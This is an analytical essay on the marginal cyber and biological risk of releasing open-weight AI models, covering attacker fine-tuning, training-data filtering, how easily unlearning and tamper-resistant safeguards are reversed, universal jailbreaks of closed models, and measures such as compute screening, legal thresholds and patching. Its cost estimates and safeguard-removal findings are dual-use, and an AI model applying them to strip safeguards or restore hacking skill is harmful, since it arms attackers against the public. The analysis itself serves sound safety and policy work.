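For a single skill, a simple model of the added ability is:

added ability = ability as released + gain from training − best ability available otherwise

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is how much more a particular attacker could achieve with them, on a given budget, than with the best alternative. The alternatives include an older open-weight model trained on the same budget. If the best alternative is better than the new model, the release adds nothing, because the attacker can keep using the alternative.

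In a hypothetical example, a new model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill, the best older model scores 36, and training adds 15 points to either.

| Comparison | New model | Old model | Added ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trained | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Only the new model trained | 55 | 36 | 19 |
| Both trained | 55 | 51 | 4 |

For an attacker who can train models, the fair comparison is between the trained new model and the trained old one. Training adds 15 points to both, so the release adds 4. Comparing the trained new model with the untrained old one gives 19, which includes the 15 points the attacker could already gain by training the old model.

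OpenAI's gpt-oss study made this uneven comparison, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimated the rival open-weight models. They partly corrected for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with browsing added. Because the uneven comparison tends to exaggerate what a release adds, it strengthens OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little in biology. When they compared gpt-oss without browsing to the other open-weight models, at least one rival matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

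The added ability also depends on what the attacker can already do. A state whose own hackers perform at a level of 60 gains nothing from a model that reaches 55. A criminal with stolen access to a closed model gains only whatever the open model can do beyond the closed one.

A closed model is an alternative to open weights only to the extent that an attacker can get it to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its test, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Attackers can get more help from other closed models. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

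Developers can repair a closed model, and governments can restrict it. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in the same way. Anyone with the hardware to run the best open-weight model published so far can keep using it, so each better release permanently raises the minimum capability available to them.

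### How small additions accumulate

If developers keep publishing models that are each 4 points better than the last, every release has the same small marginal effect, but the total effect grows. The table continues the invented example.

| New releases | Score as released | Score after training | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 51 | – | – |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 4 | 4 |
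| 5 | 56 | 71 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 76 | 91 | 4 | 40 |

Every developer in this sequence could truthfully report that its model added little to what was already available, yet the tenth release gives attackers a model that scores more than twice as high as the original.

Training also lets attackers reach a dangerous level sooner, even though it cancels out when releases are compared. Suppose serious harm becomes possible at a score of 70. Attackers would reach that score with the ninth release if they used models as released, but with the fifth if they trained them. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about two and a half months apart. At that pace, training would get attackers to 70 about ten months sooner.

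A developer could detect small increases in risk that add up across releases by comparing each release with the best open-weight model on a fixed past date. It could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did when it checked whether the trained gpt-oss would reach OpenAI's High level. Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to the change relative to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. That is also a good reason to have an absolute limit, since a developer who decides that the total increase is too large can't reverse any of the releases.

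Absolute limits can block a model's release even when attackers already have an equally capable one. Withholding it then protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits.

### The argument from checkability

The argument that checkable skills make a release riskier rests on four premises:

1. A computer can check whether some harmful tasks have succeeded.
2. An attacker who has the weights can use those checks to improve the model.
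3. The attacker couldn't get the same improvement without the new release.
4. The improvement helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

Computers can check many individual steps in hacking, but they are worse at checking whole intrusions and cannot accurately check most fraud or laboratory work. The argument therefore applies mainly to computer security.

In computer security, experiments have shown that attackers could greatly improve small models. A larger model may have less left to learn because its developer has already used the same kinds of automatic check to train it, and gpt-oss is probably an example. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve their models with techniques applied after initial training, so attackers may have less to add to other models too.

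Suppose the developer in the example does most of the training itself and publishes the new model at 52 instead of 40, leaving only 3 points for an attacker to gain. The release is no safer, because an attacker who can train still ends up at 55, and someone who can only download models now gets 52. That is 16 points more than the old model offered, rather than 4 points more. The skill reaches many more people, and none of them has to build a verifier. GLM-5.3's developer, for example, trained the model on security tasks and then published it.

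The claim that attackers need the new release is the weakest part of the argument. In the Linux privilege-escalation study, a four-billion-parameter model became a good specialist for about $121, and with a better scaffold, GLM-5.1 scored almost as high as GLM-5.3 on CyberGym.

One important exception is that a modest improvement in the released model can make a task trainable for the first time, because reinforcement learning works poorly when a model almost never succeeds. Suppose the old model's success rate is so low that training adds only 2 points, while the new one gains 15. The trained models then score 38 and 55, so the release adds 17 points instead of the 4 that separated the models before training. Most of the 17 points come from the new model's ability to learn the task, which can't be seen from its score as released.

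Something like this may have happened with GLM-5.3. It built a few complete attacks in Anthropic's tests on open-source projects, while GLM-5.2 built none. If the true rates are close to those results, training on such tasks could help GLM-5.3 much more than GLM-5.2, though researchers would have to train both models to find out. Similarly, training on attacks against Chrome could help the next open-weight model much more than GLM-5.3, which never fully broke into Chrome in Epoch AI's tests.

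Attackers can sometimes remove this advantage by giving the older model a better scaffold or partial credit for intermediate steps. They could also have the older model imitate the new model's successful attempts, but they would still need the new release to do so.

### Does checking help defenders as much?

Defenders can train models with the same checks. A model that learns to find flaws can help a software company as well as a criminal, and a program can also confirm that a repair stops the attack and that the software still passes its normal tests. Defenders have the source code and records of their own networks, and they can practise on their own systems without alerting anyone. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this access lets defenders benefit more than attackers from fast automated analysis.

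Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the broader case for open models in defence. Organizations can fine-tune them on private data, inspect how they work and run them behind their own firewalls. The company argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving many organizations abilities that only a few wealthy ones would otherwise have. It also argues that the whole system matters more than the model, so a small model with security expertise might achieve similar results more cheaply.

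An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. If a program has 20 flaws and defenders have a 90% chance of repairing each one in time, the chance that at least one remains is 88%. At 99% per flaw, it falls to 18%. If the attacker also has to get through a second, independent layer with 20 flaws of its own, the chance that both layers have an opening is 77% at the lower repair rate and about 3% at the higher one. Better tools therefore help defenders most when nearly every flaw gets repaired.

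Defenders also have to get repairs installed. Hugging Face divides the work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the repair. Automatic checks speed up detection and verification, but coordinating the response and spreading the repair depend heavily on people. Hospitals, for example, can't always take equipment out of service to update it. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

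A head start gives defenders some of the time they need. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders about five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that closed models' lead of roughly six months would give people time to prepare for dangerous open ones. However, that argument is about AI systems acting on their own, and the essay presents human misuse as more troubling.

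Publishing weights reduces this head start, but it also helps defenders who never had access to the best closed models. During the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face staff first asked closed models to analyse the intruder's actions, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials it contained never left the company's systems.

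Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that attackers don't respect guardrails and "defenders need the same capabilities". Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told TechRadar that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage.

The incident is good evidence that a capable model that defenders run themselves can help in an emergency, though Hugging Face's business depends on open models. It is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights with strong attack skills, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read records of an attack, not to build one. Closed providers can also give approved defenders wider access, and TechRadar reports that Hugging Face got such access after the breach. But approval after a breach comes too late for the first response, and even approved defenders would have to send sensitive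 data to an outside company. Hugging Face advises organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends on which models each side could already use. Attackers gain most if they had only weak open models, and defenders if closed providers had turned them away. A large software company with approved access to the best closed models gains little from a weaker open one, except perhaps privacy.

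### Why biology is different

In biology, the availability of automatic checks is a poor guide to the danger of releasing a model's weights. Attackers can't easily reward a model for successful laboratory work, so most of the risk comes from what the model already knows and how well it can explain it. OpenAI's biology results are consistent with this, since most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing.

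In the simple model, the training gain is small for both the old and new releases. If the new model contains useful knowledge that the old one lacks, trial and error on the old one is unlikely to supply it. An attacker might be able to add it through examples or web browsing, but only if it is available elsewhere. A new release could therefore add more risk in biology than in a checkable field where attackers can train older models to catch up.

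How much such knowledge adds is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that information about dangerous viruses was already on the internet. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, and suggested that carrying out the attack might be harder than finding the information. Models have since improved, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

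Hacking and biological attacks also differ in the harm they could do. A failed attempt to break into a computer usually does little damage, and a successful one usually affects a limited number of machines. A single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and no one can deliver a remedy as quickly as a software company can patch a browser. A release that makes such an attack slightly more likely could therefore be more dangerous than one that makes hacking much easier.

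### An acceleration or a step change?

The release of GLM-5.3 made the claims in this debate testable. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He did expect more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" rather than a step change in risk.

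Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and others in the coding platform GitLab, and people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert thought "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had warned in measured terms of a new period of instability.

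Lambert still thinks that harm requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, an attacker who has GLM-5.3's Firefox attack also has to get people to visit a malicious web page. That is a real obstacle, though criminals have long experience luring people to such pages.

The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the question. It includes flaws that defenders found and reported, and Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. But attackers can also use what they learn from published fixes until everyone has installed them. The disclosures also don't show whether people used open or closed models to find the flaws, or whether anyone had given a model extra training.

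Even if Lambert is right about acceleration, the absolute risk can become large. In the invented example, no single release raises the score sharply, but ten releases together more than double it. Training accelerates this further because it lets some attackers reach a given level several releases early.

Anthropic is more worried. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. Their tests support this conclusion for people who use models as released, but don't show what attackers could have achieved by training GLM-5.2. Attackers with the skill to train that model could gain less from GLM-5.3 than the tests suggest, or more if GLM-5.3 is the first open-weight model that succeeds often enough to learn through training to build complete attacks.

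According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Waiting is riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model if evidence later shows it is dangerous.

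A column in Lawfare argues that governments can't keep dangerous models away from bad actors and should focus on securing public and private computer systems. Better security would reduce the absolute risk from every hacking model already in circulation, including any that attackers trained in secret. But it would take years and do little about biological weapons.

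## Which safeguards hold when attackers can train the model?

A well-equipped attacker can eventually train away any known safeguard inside an open-weight model. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and the best evidence for it comes from biology. Two Chinese developers tried something similar with hacking in autumn 2026, but one of them, Moonshot, found in its own test that its model kept most of its hacking skill. Some measures outside the model, such as faster patching, work regardless of how the attacker has trained it.

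### Leaving hacking out of the model

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding material.

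Moonshot AI acted because Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill was growing along with its other abilities. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. In the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) writes that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security content in the "mid-training" data, which a model reads between its initial training and its post-training. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, although training it on security tasks is close to that.

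Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The models received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeded if their attack let them run code of their choice. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

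The test may have been small. Solving 19 and 17 of 21 tasks would give these percentages, so the difference could be just two tasks, although a larger test could give the same percentages.

The released model also still succeeds often enough to learn from practice. It solves 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, so if attempts at the same task are independent, single attempts succeed at least 43% of the time on average. That rate is far higher than reinforcement learning needs, unless the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

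Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule lets open-weight models keep getting better at hacking as long as closed ones stay ahead, and K3.1 Pro did outperform Kimi K3. Closed models are also harder for attackers to use than the rule implies, because their providers can monitor accounts and block requests.

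Tencent announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out material on exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Tencent says it trained Hy4 on defensive security data and gave priority to proof-of-concept work. It promised to publish the weights within days, along with system cards describing the model's abilities and risks. Reuters reported no test results, so the size of the filtering's effect is unclear.

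Defensive training may also make a model better at attacking. A proof of concept often shows that a flaw is real by triggering it, and both MiMo-V2.6 and GLM-5.3 got better at building attacks after training that included finding or triggering flaws.

Leaving a skill out of a model's training has one advantage over training the model to refuse, which is that an attacker who removes the refusals recovers less if the model never learned the skill. Attackers may not even need to remove refusals. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when American and British government testers asked it to.

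### What would it cost to train the skill back?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how easily an attacker could restore the skill that Moonshot or Tencent removed. Xiaomi's experiment with a nine-billion-parameter model gives a rough idea. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 security tasks raised that model's score by 15.7 points, while Moonshot's removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points. The models and tests were different, so the comparison shows only that a short training run can produce a gain as large as that loss.

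At the prices estimated earlier, the computing for 1,000 short tasks on one of the largest open-weight models might cost $70,000 to $140,000, and long tasks could cost over a million dollars. The hardware would be a bigger obstacle for most attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 processors before any training starts. This hardware requirement would keep out a lone individual whether or not Moonshot had removed anything.

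A criminal group would have little reason to pay for the training when it could use GLM-5.3 instead. One developer's restraint reduces what attackers can do only if its model would otherwise have been the best available to them.

A proper test would train the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same tasks and measure how much computing the filtered one needs to match the unfiltered one's performance. Moonshot could run this test or give outside testers both versions.

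### Missing facts and missing skills

Reinforcement learning can restore a missing skill but is a very poor way to find a missing fact. Suppose a task depends on a fact with a million equally likely values. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a correct guess. The verifier would also have to compare each guess with the right value, so an attacker who can write it already has the fact. If the only check is a laboratory experiment, each guess takes materials and time.

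Building an exploit depends mostly on abilities that a good coding model already has, such as reading code, running a program and trying something else after a failure. A developer who removes security material from the training data but keeps general coding leaves these abilities in place. If the model can combine them into a working exploit even once in 100 attempts, an attacker who can reliably check the results can train the model by rewarding those successes. The attacker can also supply the missing facts more easily, because software documentation and reports of known flaws are public.

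This is why the same safeguard can work differently in biology and hacking. In biology, an attacker has to find the missing information, recognize which sources are right and give them to the model. A novice may not know what is missing. An experienced biologist would find these steps much easier, but also needs the model less.

Hacking can also depend on facts a model lacks, as the small Linux privilege-escalation model's failures with containers suggest. And biology involves some skills, such as planning experiments, that a model could practise if someone built an accurate way to check its work.

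### The evidence on filtering

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the strongest results on filtering training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from some models' training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than models with existing protections added after training, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

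Filtering stops a model from supplying dangerous information itself, but the filtered models could still use such information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. They could therefore still help someone who already has the right documents.

An attacker repeating the test would also find the training text harder to get than the computing power. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes roughly nine hours on one rented H100 and costs less than $30. But the attacker would first have to collect that much relevant text, equivalent to about 2,000 books. A state biological programme might have suitable material of its own, but a lone individual almost certainly wouldn't.

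It is unclear how well the result carries over to current models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Their review shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, including O'Brien and Casper, so it isn't independent confirmation of that study.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI found that roughly halving some of gpt-oss's biology material made little difference, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the effects of filtering in protein models did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Halving the material is much weaker than removing nearly all of it, because the same fact may appear in many of a large model's training documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering probably matter, but developers often publish too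 little about them for outsiders to compare methods.

They do see a pattern in the evidence. Removing material about a whole scientific or engineering field seems to give durable protection, while removing toxic language, examples of compliance with harmful requests or a narrow scientific topic does not. This suggests that a developer would have to remove much of the material about computer security to get similar protection against hacking. The resulting model would be less useful to defenders, and perhaps to programmers who want to write secure code. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an open problem.

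Filtering takes little computing power, but its mistakes are hard to correct. The method in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. If a filter misses something, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run and may have to start again. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial obstacle to filtering, which is that the strong coding ability customers value can also help with cyberattacks.

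For biology, thorough filtering could stop a novice who relies on the model for knowledge, and would slow a criminal group without specialists. It would do much less against a state or a well-funded group with its own experts and data. For hacking, the light filtering Moonshot tried would stop very few attackers who have the hardware to train the model.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned something dangerous. With unlearning, they try to remove the knowledge or make it unusable. With tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that the simulated attacks make little progress. If either method worked well, developers could keep useful training data and still publish the weights.

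So far these protections have often been fragile. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers reversed unlearning techniques by fine-tuning models on fewer than 100 examples. DeepSeekMath, by comparison, used 776,000 examples to teach a model mathematics. That fewer than 100 were enough to reverse unlearning suggests that the protected models still had most of the knowledge and had only stopped including it in their output. Bengio and colleagues add that people with the technical skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse a related method, which alters how the model represents harmful concepts.

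The finding covers several techniques, so it doesn't prove that every future method will fail as easily. Still, a good test result isn't very reassuring, because small changes in how researchers test a protection can make it look much more durable than it is (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

Even a better method would only make harmful training harder. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make such training too burdensome. A developer could report how much more data, computing and expert time an attacker needs to overcome a protection, which would be more informative than calling a model "tamper-resistant".

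A safeguard that makes a model more expensive to modify works only until one group pays the extra cost and publishes its modified copy. Suppose the safeguard adds $50,000 to the cost, and 40 groups want to use the model for harm. If each group has to modify its own copy, together they pay an extra $2 million. If the first group publishes its copy, the other 39 can use it without paying the extra $50,000.

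Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless datasets can also unintentionally erode its safety training. An attacker might therefore find a suitable model among those that companies and hobbyists have modified for other purposes.

Current tamper-resistant methods may delay a lone individual who cannot download an already modified copy. They are unlikely to delay a criminal group with one competent engineer for long, and even less likely to stop a well-funded group or a state.

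### Measures outside the model

Other measures limit the attacker's access to weights, computers and checks, or protect the systems under attack. The table gives a judgement of which attackers each measure would stop.

| Measure | Would stop or slow | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Almost everyone, until publication | Anyone after publication, or a state that steals the weights first |
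| Checks by cloud and training services | Individuals and criminal groups that want to train the largest models | Anyone training a small model on their own hardware, or a state with its own data centres |
| Legal duties for people who modify models | Companies that publish modified models | Criminals and states |
| Limits on queries to malware detectors | Individuals and criminal groups that practise against the vendor's live service | A state that can study the product itself, or anyone training for a different task |
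| Faster patching | Attackers who depend on known flaws | Attackers with unknown flaws, and those who use fraud or biological weapons |

Delaying the release of a model's weights temporarily preserves all of the developer's options. If the developer first offers the model as a monitored service, it can also watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Casper and colleagues describe this as a main benefit of staged deployment. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about a week and a half before publishing the weights.

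A monitored service shows how people use the model as released, but very little about what they could do after training it. The developer would have to test that itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The delay before releasing the weights must also be long enough for defenders to install fixes, and Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 probably wasn't. A delay loses most of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

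Developers lose nearly all control over a model once they publish its weights, so Tse and colleagues argue that tests should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. The lower threshold would also leave some margin for capabilities that attackers might add through training.

### Checks by cloud and training providers

An attacker who wants to train a very large model usually has to rent processors. Renting the 70 H100s needed just to hold K3 in memory would cost $4,200 to $5,000 a day at the usual rates. A provider could reasonably ask such a customer for proof of identity and a description of the project.

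Small training runs are much harder for a compute provider to notice. The reinforcement learning for the Linux privilege-escalation model took 46 processor-hours, about as much as many student projects. A provider that checked every customer with a run that size would mostly be checking students and small companies, and an attacker with a few good graphics cards could train the model without renting any.

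How much a provider can see also depends on the service. A company that rents out whole machines knows who is paying and how much they use, but often can't see what the customer is training. A hosted-training service such as Tinker runs the training itself, so it can inspect the tasks and rewards. But Casper and colleagues point out that several studies have produced harmful behaviour by fine-tuning models through such services.

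Dual-use tasks would make inspection harder. A security company and a criminal group could submit the same collection of known software flaws, with rewards that look the same, so the provider would have to judge the customer as well as the data.

Attackers are also hard to find when they are rare. Suppose a service has 100,000 customers and ten of them are malicious. A screening system that catches 90% of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be malicious, so staff would have to investigate each one before closing it. Screening only the largest jobs would make the number of investigations manageable, but would miss attackers training small specialist models.

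### Would the law cover a small malicious run?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so the threshold for that model would be a third of that, 700,000 hours, or about $1.8 million to $2.1 million at current rental prices. A $100,000 training run would reach about 5% of the threshold. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined, with a budget of at least $1 million, could stay below it.

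If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure, which is a third of 10^25 operations for models in the Act's highest risk category. That would take about 2.3 million H100-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, and would cost roughly $6 million to $7 million. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on all the reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

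The threshold exempts ordinary businesses that adapt models for their own work. Lowering it enough to include a $121 training run would cover a huge number of them and still do little about criminals. The Act's duties for model providers apply when someone puts a model on the European market, and an attacker who keeps a specialist model private doesn't do that. Laws against computer intrusion already cover what the attacker does with the model.

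Current proposals in the US Congress also focus on developers of advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models blocked. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, but someone who trains a downloaded copy in private isn't releasing it and would have no reason to apply. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which doesn't obviously cover an attack the user intended.

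These bills could matter more before release, by keeping an American developer from publishing a dangerous model. They would have less influence over Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. If officials decided that publishing weights counts as an export, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to remove more hacking skill from their models than Moonshot did.

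### Limiting practice against malware detectors

A security vendor can make its product poorly suited to checking a model's outputs during training. It could cap the number of files each customer may submit, verify the identity of customers who need more, and look for accounts that send long series of similar files.

Even a generous cap could slow training considerably. The cryptography experiment by Muzsai and colleagues used about 8,000 attempts, a small number for reinforcement learning. At 100 files a day, one account would need 80 days, and the vendor would probably update the detector several times in that period. An attacker with 20 accounts would need only four days, so how well the cap works depends on whether the vendor can recognize accounts run by the same attacker.

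The vendor can also return only "blocked" or "allowed" instead of a detailed risk score. Attackers could then reward the model only for complete success, not for small improvements, and complete success may be too rare for a weak model to learn from. But legitimate analysts use detailed results to understand threats, so the vendor might reserve them for customers it has vetted.

No one appears to have measured how much these limits slow down training. They should work best against individuals and criminal groups who need the live service to check whether they have succeeded. A state could buy the product through a front company and study it for months. The limits also don't affect training on tasks that don't require a commercial detector, such as exploiting known flaws in public software.

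### Faster patching

A patch that removes a flaw stops every attack that depends on that flaw, whichever model built the attack, but organizations have to install it quickly. Suppose attackers need 48 hours to turn a published fix into a working attack, the time limit Epoch AI set for GLM-5.3 in its Firefox tests. Installing the fix after three days instead of 30 then reduces an organization's exposure from 28 days to one. If attackers need only 12 hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attempt, exposure falls from 29.5 days to 2.5, still a reduction of more than 90%.

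Software makers can shorten the exposure further. Mozilla, for example, could withhold the code for Firefox fixes until the update is ready. But outside programmers could then not review security fixes in advance, which is one of the benefits of open development.

Patching won't stop an attacker who has found a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. States and well-funded groups are the most likely to know of such flaws, although GLM-5.3 found several in a day of testing by Anthropic. Organizations also need defences that limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

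In computer security, fast patching makes custom training a worse investment. A model trained to exploit one common weakness loses most of its value when its likely victims fix that weakness, and the attacker then has to find another target and pay for training again. Biology has no equivalent to patching that works in days, so it has to rely more on suppliers of biological materials checking their customers.
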